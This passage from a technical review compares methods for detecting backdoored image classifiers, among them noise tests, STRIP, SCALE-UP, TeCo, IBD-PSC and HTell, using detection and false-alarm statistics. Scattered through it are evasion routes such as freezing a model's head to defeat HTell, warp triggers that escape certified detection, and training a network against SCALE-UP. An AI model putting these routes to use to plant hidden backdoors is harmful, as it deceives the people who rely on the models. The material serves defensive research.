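For CIFAR-10, σ is 1.14. With a threshold of $s=0.6$ and π at 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers up to $1.14\times(-0.253+1.645)$ long, or about 1.59. If π is 0.70, it covers only those up to 0.31, and if π is 0.6 or less, it covers none. The full-contrast 3-by-3 patch has a length of 5.2, so the guarantee would cover it only if fewer than one noisy copy in a million were classified outside the target class. The detector draws 1,024 copies per image, far too few to confirm that.

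At σ = 1.14, a trigger of length 0.75 shifts an image by only two thirds of a standard deviation of the noise. By the same inequality, if the target class gets 95% of the votes with the trigger, it must already get at least 84% without it. For short triggers, high robustness at this noise scale therefore has little to do with the trigger. It means that noise alone sends most clean images to the target class. This is the sink effect, and the proof is about backdoors that show it.

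A defender cannot check the condition for a suspect model, because π and Δ depend on a trigger that only the attacker knows. But an attacker can use the proof to identify designs that the detector is guaranteed to catch. To fall outside the guarantee, the attacker needs a longer trigger or one that noise easily destroys, such as a warp, which the detector misses.

### Detection rates and false alarms

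To test the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks per dataset with randomly generated triggers no longer than 0.75. They kept only models in which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time and clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. The appendix to *CBD* repeats the test with triggers between 0.75 and 1.5. The table shows the best results over all settings of σ and β, with the share of attacks that the proof guarantees will be detected in brackets.

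| Dataset | Detected, triggers up to 0.75 | Clean models flagged | Detected, triggers of 0.75 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% (98%) | 0% | 100% (68%) |
| SVHN | 100% (84%) | 0% | 100% (76%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% (98%) | 6% | 100% (100%) |
| TinyImageNet | 72% (40%) | 10% | 84% (28%) |

The detector caught every attack that the proof covers. But random patterns are hard for a network to learn, so the attackers had to poison a fairly large share of the training images, between 7.8% and 15.3%. The clean models were also weak on the harder datasets, with accuracy of about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs.

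A second experiment used three better-known triggers: a small noisy patch, a faint chessboard pattern and a blended overlay. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of trigger and dataset, and set σ by their own rule. They compared their results with those of three other model-level detectors. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm try to reconstruct the trigger, while MNTD trains a separate classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. The table shows detection rates averaged over the three triggers.

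| Detector | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Clean models flagged, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 48% | 92% | 63% | 20%, 40%, 20% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 70% | 78% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| MNTD | 7% | 12% | 88% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| CBD, β = 0 | 83% | 85% | 65% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| CBD, β = 0.2 | 93% | 95% | 78% | 0%, 0%, 25% |

Xiang and colleagues gave K-Arm and MNTD an advantage by setting their thresholds to catch as many backdoored models as possible while flagging 5% of the clean ones. With its threshold set the same way, the LDP caught 89% of backdoored models overall, compared with 83% for K-Arm and 36% for MNTD. On CIFAR-10 it caught 73%, fewer than K-Arm (78%) and MNTD (88%).

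The most permissive setting is hard to recommend for CIFAR-10. It catches the same share of backdoored models as K-Arm but flags five times as many clean ones. If 1 in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, a defender would get about 32 false alarms for each backdoor found. At β = 0, the detector raised no false alarms but missed half of the patch backdoors and more than half of the overlay backdoors.

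The guarantee also covered a smaller share of patch attacks than of chessboard attacks, because patches have a large ℓ2 norm. At β = 0.2, it covered 15% of patch attacks on GTSRB, 65% on SVHN and 25% on CIFAR-10. For the chessboard pattern, which changes each pixel value by only a few brightness levels, it covered 85% to 100% of attacks.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether an unbalanced training set could cause false alarms. Poisoning adds images to the target class, so a high LDP might just reflect that imbalance. They trained 20 clean SVHN models on 3,000 images per class and 20 more with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average LDP was about 0.45 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, so the imbalance made little difference.

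Training the shadow models takes most of the computing time. On a single graphics card, training 100 of them takes about 52 minutes for CIFAR-10, while training 50 takes about 34 hours for TinyImageNet. The defender can reuse them to test other models that do the same task. Ten shadow models worked nearly as well as 100, but reducing their training data hurt detection more. With only 100 training images per class for the shadow models, detection of patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 35% at β = 0.2. Increasing β to 0.4 raised it to 60%.

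### Noise inside the network

A test can also add noise to the network instead of the image. BAN, a detector by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), multiplies each neuron's weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its bias $b$ by $1+\xi$, with a limit on the size of $\delta$ and $\xi$. The noise is adversarial because BAN searches for the values that maximize the loss on clean images. The resulting errors are spread over many classes in a clean model, but many of them go to the target class in a backdoored one.

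The outcome varied between searches, so Xu and colleagues also look for a mask that keeps the internal features the model needs to classify clean images correctly. They then invert the mask, so that the noisy model can use only the remaining features. This hardly changes a clean model's accuracy under noise, but a backdoored model's accuracy drops sharply and its predictions concentrate in the target class.

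On CIFAR-10, BAN identified 290 of 300 backdoored models, from five attacks and three network designs, and flagged none of 60 clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 86.4% for the best competitor and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. It found 59 of the 60 models with a warping trigger. Gaussian noise on the pixels destroys such a trigger, but noise on the neurons acts on the trained network, which still contains the backdoor. But the defender needs the weights and some correctly labelled images. A check took 56 seconds for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

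Xu and colleagues also retrain a model using the neuron noise to remove its backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that the original trigger mostly stops working after this retraining, but other small changes to the image can still activate the backdoor.

*ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) skips the search and adds very strong random noise, with a variance of 10,000, to the output of every layer. The predictions then no longer depend on the input, and each network has its own fixed distribution of predicted classes. In backdoored networks, nearly all the predictions fall into the target class. Ren and Li attribute this to the large share of the output space that the target class occupies. Their score for the distribution is 0 when one class gets every prediction and higher otherwise. Backdoored models averaged between 0 and 0.10, and clean ones between 0.31 and 0.58.

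Ren and Li report 100% accuracy, but they set the threshold empirically, and the score depends on network size. Among backdoored traffic-sign networks, the score was 0.003 with nine convolutional layers and 0.253 with six. The average clean model on that dataset scored 0.483, so the smallest network was about halfway between the backdoored and clean groups. Their figure for BAN, 97.22%, exactly matches the average in the BAN paper, which suggests they quoted it instead of running BAN on their own models.

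*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that feeds random feature vectors into a model's final layers, known as the head, and averages the output probabilities. If one class has an unusually high average, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, it caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The paper also compares HTell with DQ, which looks only for the class with the largest average weights in the last layer. On a sample of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, HTell caught 99% and wrongly flagged 2%, while DQ caught 58% and wrongly flagged 16%. Noise was therefore a much more reliable test than average weights on these models, though DQ was faster, at 0.2 milliseconds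 per model.

HTell detected 96.5% of backdoored models, with a 4.9% false alarm rate, using the share of random vectors assigned to each class. Using average class probabilities instead raised detection to 99.0% and false alarms to 5.2%. The small difference is encouraging for defenders who see only the model's top class.

An all-to-all backdoor produces no single dominant class for HTell's usual rule or the LDP to find. For these backdoors, Yu and colleagues instead compare the whole pattern of average probabilities with that of known clean models. This version detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models.

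An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it quite easily by training a clean model, freezing its head, and then training only the earlier layers to plant the backdoor. HTell caught 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and their clean accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. When Yu and colleagues added the noise one block earlier, detection recovered to about 90%, so the enlarged target region evidently doesn't have to be in the head. Noise added to the input passes through all the layers, so freezing the head might not defeat tests that use it, but the HTell experiments did not include titration or CBD.

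### How well the results carry over

Model-level detectors often do worse on models that the detectors' developers did not choose. Yu and colleagues reran seven older detectors, including DQ, on their sample of 1,582 models with newly tuned thresholds. Neural Cleanse caught 53% to 61% of backdoored models on the three larger datasets and flagged 13% to 18% of clean ones. BARBIE, a recent detector, caught 88% of backdoored models overall but flagged 59% of clean ones, perhaps because the clean models varied more than those in its original tests.

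*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. A selection of the defences performed substantially worse when retested on harder data and against stealthier attacks. The drop in CBD's detection rate on TinyImageNet fits this pattern. There is even less evidence for Titration, since all its published results come from digits and 32-by-32 photographs.

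One kind of test may detect a backdoor that another misses. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the network's internal features and its parameters. Attacks with a small trace in one of these places often had a large one elsewhere. Grond, for example, hid well in the parameters, as designed, but needed comparatively large changes to the image. Tajalli and colleagues also warn that an attack can look stealthy because it has failed. In their tests, one adaptive patch attack worked on less than 3% of CIFAR-100 images when it poisoned 0.3% of the training data. A noise test that passes such a model has missed very little, so detection rates are most informative when the study also reports how often the trigger works.

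## Detectors that use other perturbations, compared on benchmarks

If a working trigger dominates the prediction, it should also do so under disturbances other than Gaussian noise. Several input-level detectors use this idea by blending other images into the input, multiplying its pixel values or altering the network itself. Their developers tested them on many more kinds of trigger than Grosse and colleagues did and reported scores for single inputs, which the original noise experiments lack.

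### Blending in other pictures

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a defender who can read the model's output probabilities and has some clean images. For each incoming image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random and superimpose each one on a copy of $x$.
2. Run the $N$ blends through the model and record the probability $q_{nk}$ that it gives class $k$ for blend $n$.
3. Calculate the entropy of each blend's probabilities and average the results:

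$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k q_{nk}\log_2 q_{nk}.$$

STRIP flags $x$ if $H(x)$ is below a threshold. A clean 8 with a 3 on top of it is ambiguous, so the model spreads its probability over several digits. If the 8 carries a working trigger, the model gives nearly all the probability to the target class, whatever image is placed on top.

$H$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions, while $W_\sigma$ is the entropy of the votes. Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes, which is slightly different from what the formula measures. If the model classifies half the blends as a 3 and half as a 5, each time with full confidence, the votes have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two classes, but $H$ is zero. STRIP therefore detects confidence more than agreement, and it works because blending usually makes a model unsure about clean images.

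Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. They assume that the entropies for these images follow a normal distribution and, for a false positive rate of 1%, place the threshold at the distribution's first percentile. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case, with 100 blends per image. The table shows the share of triggered images that STRIP missed.

| Dataset and trigger | Missed at 2% false positives | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
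|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, large heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. When the small CIFAR-10 trigger was 90% transparent, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a shallower network with a clean accuracy of about 70%, it missed 0.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the missed images no longer fooled the network, so missing them would have done the defender little harm.

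STRIP also separated clean from triggered images perfectly when the trigger was a Hello Kitty overlay at 70% transparency, but the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.0035, and the highest of any triggered image was 0.0024. Later studies found STRIP much weaker against blended overlays.

### Multiplying pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, and cap the results at 1. Their score, scaled prediction consistency, is the share of these copies that keep the class $C(x)$ of the original image:

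$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{\#\{n\in S: C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}}{|S|},\qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}.$$

A high score suggests a trigger. The defender needs only the predicted class and can work without clean images, although 100 clean images per class help correct for classes that are unusually stable. Unlike $W_\sigma$, the score compares each copy with the original prediction. It is coarse, since five copies allow only six scores.

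Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about kernel regression, which predicts the class of an input from a weighted combination of the training images. They assume an RBF kernel, which gives nearby images more weight, and training images drawn independently from a uniform distribution. For a triggered image $x'$, a target class $t$ and any multiplier $n\ge 1$, they show that

$$\lim_{N_p\to N_b} C(n\cdot x')=t,$$

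where $N_p$ is the number of poisoned training images and $N_b$ the number of clean ones. In this limit, half of the training set is poisoned, far more than in a realistic attack. The theorem also covers only triggered images, so it does not explain why clean images should change class.

The experiments went well beyond the conditions of the theorem. With only 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack success rate was below 70%, but the AUC was still above 0.95 on triggered images that the model classified as the target class. When Guo and colleagues included triggered images on which the attack failed, the AUC was lower but still above 0.8. Separating successful from failed triggers avoids the problem in the Grosse study, where failed triggers could have produced the correlation between attack success and stability.

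Multiplication has a drawback that noise does not. A pixel at 0.4 reaches full brightness when multiplied by 3, so a white square on a mid-grey background disappears. A clean image with only black and white pixels doesn't change, so it scores a perfect 1. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes both effects and attributes many of SCALE-UP's errors to them.

Guo and colleagues also trained a backdoored network to classify brightened triggered images correctly, so that it would evade their detector. The detector's AUC fell to 0.467, no better than guessing. However, Gaussian noise of magnitude below 0.3 greatly reduced this attack's success rate but had little effect on the ordinary patch trigger. This gives some independent support for the finding that patch triggers survive noise.

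### Disturbing the network instead of the image

Hou and colleagues scale the network's weights because these, unlike pixel values, have no upper limit. Their detector, IBD-PSC, alters the batch normalisation layers found in many networks, which standardise the internal features, multiply them by a learned factor γ and add a learned constant β. They multiply γ and β by 1.5 in the last few of these layers. To choose how many layers to alter in the first version, they add one at a time until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. They then build four more versions, each with one more altered layer than the last.

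The score is the average probability that these five networks give to the class the original network predicted, and a score above 0.9 counts as suspicious. The defender needs the weights and about 100 clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average probability for clean images fell as Hou and colleagues altered more layers, while the average for triggered images hardly changed. In a network without a backdoor, both averages fell at the same rate.

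They offer a proof that a large enough scaling factor always has this effect. They assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that the trigger changes the image very little. They argue that if such a small change moves images of every class into the target class, the target's cloud must be the widest. Far from the centre, any point is more likely to belong to the widest cloud than to another. Raising γ and β moves features outwards, so clean images are eventually classified as the target class, as triggered images already are.

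The proof assumes a small trigger, with a Euclidean length far below 1. This is doubtful for the most common attack, since a full-contrast 3-by-3 colour patch can have a length of 5.2. Hou and colleagues argue that patches qualify because they cover few pixels, but that is a different sense of "small". The proof also implies that clean images of the target class keep their prediction under strong scaling, so the detector should flag them by mistake. In practice, this happened with some triggers but not others.

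*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses dropout to find poisoned images in a training set, in a setting where the defender has the data and trains the network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero. It is normally used during training, but PSBD applies it while the trained network makes predictions. The method runs each training image several times with dropout and once without, and treats the image as suspect if the predicted probabilities change little. It also needs a set of unlabelled clean images, which in the pilot experiments was 5% of the size of the training set.

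At a suitable dropout rate on CIFAR-10, about 80% of predictions for clean images changed class, while almost none did for triggered images, whether the trigger was a patch or a warp. Nearly all the clean images that changed class were reclassified as the target, much as they are under strong noise in the whole-model tests. Li and colleagues suggest that training makes some neurons favour particular classes, so the network follows this bias when dropout removes the details that identify a clean image. But on Tiny ImageNet, most clean images were reclassified as a class other than the target.

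They first tried a score closer to $W_\sigma$, the standard deviation of the top class's probability over repeated runs of each image with dropout. It was clearly lower for patch triggers than for clean images, but for the warp it was sometimes as high or higher, possibly because of a weakness it shares with $W_\sigma$. If dropout sends a clean image to the target class on almost every run, the predictions agree and the image looks stable.

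### Uneven robustness as a sign of a trigger

TeCo is based on what seems to be the opposite idea. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, apply 15 common kinds of corruption to an image, each at five levels of severity. These include three kinds of noise, four of blur, simulated snow and fog, and JPEG compression. For each kind, they record the lowest level at which the predicted class changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score suggests a trigger. Like SCALE-UP, TeCo needs only the predicted class and no clean images.

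Suppose a clean image changes class at level 2 under eight kinds of corruption and at level 3 under the other seven, which gives it a TeCo score of 0.5. Suppose also that a triggered image keeps its class at every level under ten kinds of corruption, including all three kinds of noise, but loses it at level 1 under the other five. Its score is about 2.4. Both $W_\sigma$ and TeCo would flag the triggered image, because its class is very stable under noise but its stability varies widely across corruptions.

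The two signals can occur together because each corruption damages different features. Noise leaves the average brightness of a patch intact, while blur mixes a small patch with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger, usually a simple pattern, may still work after changes to texture but not to structure, or the reverse. An ordinary object has many features of both kinds, so recognition tends to get worse at a similar rate under all corruptions.

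If a trigger survives every corruption, the prediction is as stable as it can be, which suggests a backdoor. But all 15 numbers are then 6, so the TeCo score is zero, lower than that of almost any clean image, which suggests the opposite. This may be why one of TeCo's worst results, an AUC of 0.68, was for a plain patch on a small transformer network for CIFAR-10.

Noise was the most useful group of corruptions. Averaged over all attacks, datasets and networks, TeCo had an AUC of 0.945 with the full set, 0.780 with only the three kinds of noise and 0.661 with only blur. Leaving out noise reduced the AUC to 0.771, while leaving out any other group reduced it by at most about 0.02. But TeCo scores differences between the three kinds of noise, not stability under them, so 0.780 is weak evidence of how well $W_\sigma$ would do.

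TeCo also assumes that the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied a threshold from backdoored models to a clean traffic-sign model, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They propose treating such a high rate as a sign that the model is clean, but a defender who does not yet know whether there is a backdoor may get frequent false alarms from a harmless model.

### Scores by type of trigger

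*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these comparisons, tested five detectors against nine attacks. The paper's own detector, also called TED++, needs access to the network's internal features and at least two clean images per class. It does not perturb the input or the network. At each layer, it checks how close the input's features are to those of clean images from the predicted class. The features of an image with a trigger typically start out near those of other classes and move close to those of the target class only in later layers. TED++ flags inputs whose features follow an unusual path through the layers.

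The table combines CIFAR-10 AUCs from studies by Guo, Hou, Liu, Le and their colleagues, all of which used residual networks. A range means that two or more studies tested the same detector. The SCALE-UP scores from its own paper are for the version that uses no clean images.

| Detector | Patch | Blended overlay | Warp | Sample-specific | Source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.64–0.99 | 0.45–0.74 | 0.40–0.48 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.46 |
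| SCALE-UP | 0.96–0.97 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.67–0.92 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.60 |
| TeCo | 0.91–1.00 | 0.68–0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87–0.90 | – |
| IBD-PSC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| TED++ | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 |

IBD-PSC has the best scores in the first four columns, so perturbing the network seems to work better than perturbing the image when the defender has the weights. Across all nine attacks, though, Le and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.97 for TED++, 0.89 for IBD-PSC, 0.77 for SCALE-UP and 0.69 for STRIP. The difference between TED++ and IBD-PSC comes mostly from attacks that are designed to evade detection or restricted to certain source classes.

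On traffic signs, the averages were 0.96, 0.84, 0.60 and 0.77 in the same order, so STRIP overtook SCALE-UP. On TinyImageNet, Le and colleagues compared only the strongest detectors. IBD-PSC scored higher than TED++ against three of the four attacks. Against the fourth, which combines source-specific and input-dependent triggers, IBD-PSC scored 0.34 and TED++ scored 0.79.

Like model-level detectors, these methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. STRIP missed no patch triggers on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but in later studies its AUC against patches was 0.99, 0.93, 0.79 and 0.64. SCALE-UP's AUC against the warp trigger was 0.92 in its own paper, but 0.67 and 0.72 elsewhere.

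Some of this variation comes from the network architecture. Liu and colleagues tested STRIP on a 200-class subset of ImageNet against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. The AUC was 0.42 with a convolutional network and 0.94 with a transformer, and repeating the test with new random seeds gave nearly the same results. Published averages also need checking, because Hou and colleagues list an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, but the seven scores in that row average 0.874.

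None of these comparison tables includes plain Gaussian noise as a detector. Guo and colleagues tested increasing amounts of random noise in place of multiplication, but reported the results in an appendix. Liu and colleagues mention TrojDef, an earlier defence that uses Gaussian noise, but don't compare TeCo to it. How $W_\sigma$ ranks among these methods is therefore unknown. It would be an easy baseline to add, since it needs no more access to the model than SCALE-UP does.

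### Clean images of the target class

An AUC does not show which clean images cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues counted false alarms separately for the target class and for the other classes.

| Trigger | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 73% | 29% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blended overlay | 54% | 20% | 18% | 2.6% |
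| Warp | 77% | 28% | 69% | 8.2% |
| Sample-specific | 94% | 21% | 17% | 0.6% |

SCALE-UP flagged more than half of the clean images in the target class, whatever the trigger. This would be expected if disturbances push images towards that class, because an image already in it keeps its prediction. The same could happen with $W_\sigma$ at large σ, when noise sends clean images to the target class. Comparing each copy's prediction with the original does not help, since the predictions for these clean target-class images are stable.

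Using the model's confidence helps reduce false alarms. Hou and colleagues also tried a version of IBD-PSC that checks only whether the predicted class stays the same. For the patch, this version flagged 9.8% of clean images outside the target class, compared with 1.9% for the version that uses probabilities. For the warp, the figures were closer, at 10.1% and 8.2%. Using confidence might also reduce false alarms in a noise test.

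### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs carry a trigger, and a detector catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With one triggered input in 10,000, 99% detection and 1% false positives, only about 1% of alarms are real.

Most of the published false positive rates are higher than 1%. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, the patch-trigger figures imply that SCALE-UP flags about 33% of clean images and IBD-PSC about 1.7%. Even if both caught every triggered input, only about one in 3,300 SCALE-UP alarms and one in 170 IBD-PSC alarms would be real. In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests of TeCo, averaged over seven attacks, it caught 97% of triggered images and flagged 12% of clean ones. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results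 on labelled data, so a defender without triggered examples may do worse.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that a detector achieves this takes about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. Some detectors can't be set to a rate that low. For the small square trigger on MNIST, the entropy threshold that STRIP calculates for a 0.05% false positive rate is negative. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing.

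Whether a detector's false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At a rate of 1%, a face-recognition system that admits 300 people a day would raise about three false alarms a day. If a guard responds to each by checking a badge, that is little extra work for catching an attack that might occur once a month. The same rate would be much harder to accept in a car that has to respond to every traffic sign within a fraction of a second.

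### The cost per input

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that studies of detectors report the added computing time along with the true and false positive rates. The number of times each detector runs the model gives a rough comparison of computing time. The counts below include one run for the original prediction.

| Detector | Access needed | Runs per input |
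|---|---|---|
| $W_\sigma$, one noise scale | predicted class | 251 |
| STRIP | probabilities | 11–101 |
| TeCo | predicted class | up to 76 |
| SCALE-UP | predicted class | 6 |
| IBD-PSC | weights | 6 |
| PSBD | weights and training data | 4 |
| TED++ | internal features | 1 |

STRIP's lower figure comes from a traffic-sign network on which ten blends were enough to separate all clean images from triggered ones. Those ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to an ordinary prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing the number of blends, $N$, without triggered images by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean entropies stabilizes. TeCo stops testing a corruption once the prediction changes, so stable inputs need the most runs. With a single severity level it needs at most 16 runs, and on CIFAR-10 the number of levels barely affected its AUC.

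Extra runs don't always add much delay. SCALE-UP took about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction because Guo and colleagues processed all the copies of an image at once. The computer still does about six times the work, and a customer who pays for each query pays six times as much. IBD-PSC is similarly quick if the defender keeps all six versions of the network in memory.

$W_\sigma$ needs the most model runs per input of any method in the table, partly because Grosse and colleagues chose 250 copies to measure entropy accurately, not to make a quick decision. A defender could also save runs by using a detector that needs fewer of them first. If IBD-PSC flags 1.7% of clean inputs and only flagged inputs go on to the noise test, that test adds about four runs per clean input on average. It would remove many false alarms only if the two methods made different mistakes, and clean images of the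 target class may well be stable under both.

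## Triggers that noise breaks or that the test misses

A triggered input has a low $W_\sigma$ only if the trigger keeps working in nearly every noisy copy and the rest of the picture hardly affects the prediction. Warping triggers often fail in too many of the noisy copies, and if a backdoor's effect depends on the source class, the rest of the picture still affects the prediction.

### Warps that a little noise undoes

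*CBD*, the certified detector for whole models, misses the warping attack WaNet because small amounts of noise break its trigger. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 models with a successful warping backdoor on traffic signs (GTSRB) and another 20 on house numbers (SVHN). They classified 1,024 noisy copies of each input and took the majority vote. On both datasets, the attack success rate fell quickly at small σ, while accuracy on clean images hardly dropped.

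A linear trigger detector explains why patches survive noise, but it cannot produce this result. Noise lowers such a detector's score as often as it raises it, so it hides the trigger in fewer than half of the copies and the target class keeps its majority. The target class loses its majority only if noise tends to lower the score regardless of the noise's direction. That happens when a network responds only to a nearly exact match with the trigger. WaNet networks probably respond this way, because Nguyen and Tran trained them on images with a disturbed warp and the correct label.

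As an extreme case, suppose a backdoor works only within a Euclidean distance of 1 from a triggered CIFAR-10 image, and the network predicts the original class everywhere else nearby. The noise vector's length is about 55σ and varies by only about 1% from copy to copy, so as σ increases, nearly all the noisy copies leave the region at about the same σ.

| σ | Share of votes for the target | $W_\sigma$ |
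|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0175 | 99% | 0.04 |
| 0.018 | 58% | 0.68 |
| 0.0185 | 3% | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0 |

$W_\sigma$ is low under weak noise because the trigger still works. It rises when the votes split between the target and the original class, and falls again once the original class gets nearly all of them. With much stronger noise, it rises once more, as it does for any clean image. Real warping backdoors are probably less abrupt, and the critical σ will differ between images.

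The second low stretch is easy to misread because the noisy copies now agree on a different class from the one the model predicts for the original input. Detecting this mismatch requires the extra query without noise. The mismatch is suspicious, but a clean image close to a decision boundary can also produce one.

### A stability curve that falls and rises

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, use a measure that includes this comparison. Their noise invariance is the share of $n$ noisy copies that keep the class of the original input $z$:

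$$\mathrm{Inv}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i: f(z+\varepsilon_i)=f(z)\}.$$

They calculate it at 16 noise variances between 0.001 and 3 (σ from about 0.03 to 1.7). On traffic signs with a warping backdoor, the average for clean images kept falling as the noise increased, while the average for triggered images fell and then rose.

The fall fits a trigger that stops working. The rise may come from the "sink" effect that Erichson and colleagues described, in which strong noise sends images of any class to the target class. A triggered image was already predicted as that class before noise was added, so its invariance recovers, while a clean image from another class moves further from its original prediction. *CBD* provides evidence against this explanation, because it looks for the same drift towards the target class, at σ = 1.15 on traffic signs, and does not detect warping backdoors. The two groups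 trained different networks, so the drift may occur in only some networks.

Fu and colleagues combine noise invariance with four other measures, made by pasting parts of the input into clean images and parts of clean images into the input. For each measure, they fit an outlier detector to 30 clean images. The detector needs no triggered examples and flags any unusual curve, whether its values are too high or too low. The table gives AUCs for the warping trigger.

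| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Four pasting measures | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Four pasting measures and noise invariance | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10 the pasting measures alone did no better than guessing, so the improvement depended on the noise. But the noise helped because predictions for triggered images were less stable than expected, which is the opposite of backdoor smoothing. Fu and colleagues found that noise also disabled some of their patterned triggers. Their detector was still far from reliable on CIFAR-10. At their chosen threshold, it caught 87% of warped images and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones.

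A defender who measures $W_\sigma$ at one noise scale and flags low values can therefore get very different results for a warp, depending on the scale. In the extreme example, at σ = 0.01, $W_\sigma$ is zero for the triggered image and very probably zero for a clean one too. At σ = 0.018, the triggered image scores 0.68 and looks safer than the clean one. At σ = 0.02, noisy copies of the triggered image get the same class as noisy copies of the clean original.

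Testing at several noise scales helps if the defender compares the whole curve with those of clean images and treats deviations in either direction as suspicious. Widely spaced scales could still miss a narrow peak. The change in the winning class is harder to miss, because it lasts from the point where the noise breaks the trigger until the noise ruins the image. The noise test in Fu and colleagues' method takes 480 queries per input, 30 at each of 16 scales. Measuring $W_\sigma$ with 250 copies at each of those scales would take 4,000.

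### Are faint triggers always fragile?

It would help to know in advance which triggers a given amount of noise destroys. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, propose visibility as a guide. They applied ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 images each and scored the visibility of every trigger as $(1-\mathrm{SSIM})/2$. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two images, here the clean and the triggered version. To measure robustness, they mixed noise into the triggered image $x$,

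$$x_m=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

and used the η that it takes to change the prediction. Apart from the loss of contrast, this is the same as adding noise with $\sigma=\eta/(1-\eta)$ on the scale of the pixel values.

No trigger with a visibility below 0.13 lasted to η = 0.18 (σ of about 0.22), and all the triggers that lasted through more noise were easy to see. For example, a warp with a visibility of 0.005 lasted until η = 0.072, while stripes across the whole picture, with a visibility of 0.197, lasted until η = 0.432. A small patch lasted only until η = 0.075, hardly longer than the warp. This is surprising because Grosse and colleagues found steady predictions with patches.

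The defence in the same paper adds light noise to the whole image and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. In a second stage, it adds stronger noise where the restored image differs most from the original. The table shows attack success rates before the defence and after its first stage.

| Trigger | Visibility | Before | After light noise and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
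| Warp | 0.005 | 91% | 5.6% |
| Sample-specific hidden text (ISSBA) | 0.006 | 96% | 1.6% |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.052 | 100% | 6.6% |
| Blended overlay | 0.067 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Pattern that varies with the image (Dynamic) | 0.098 | 98% | 3.8% |
| Optimised pattern (TrojanNN) | 0.137 | 99% | 47% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.185 | 99% | 92% |

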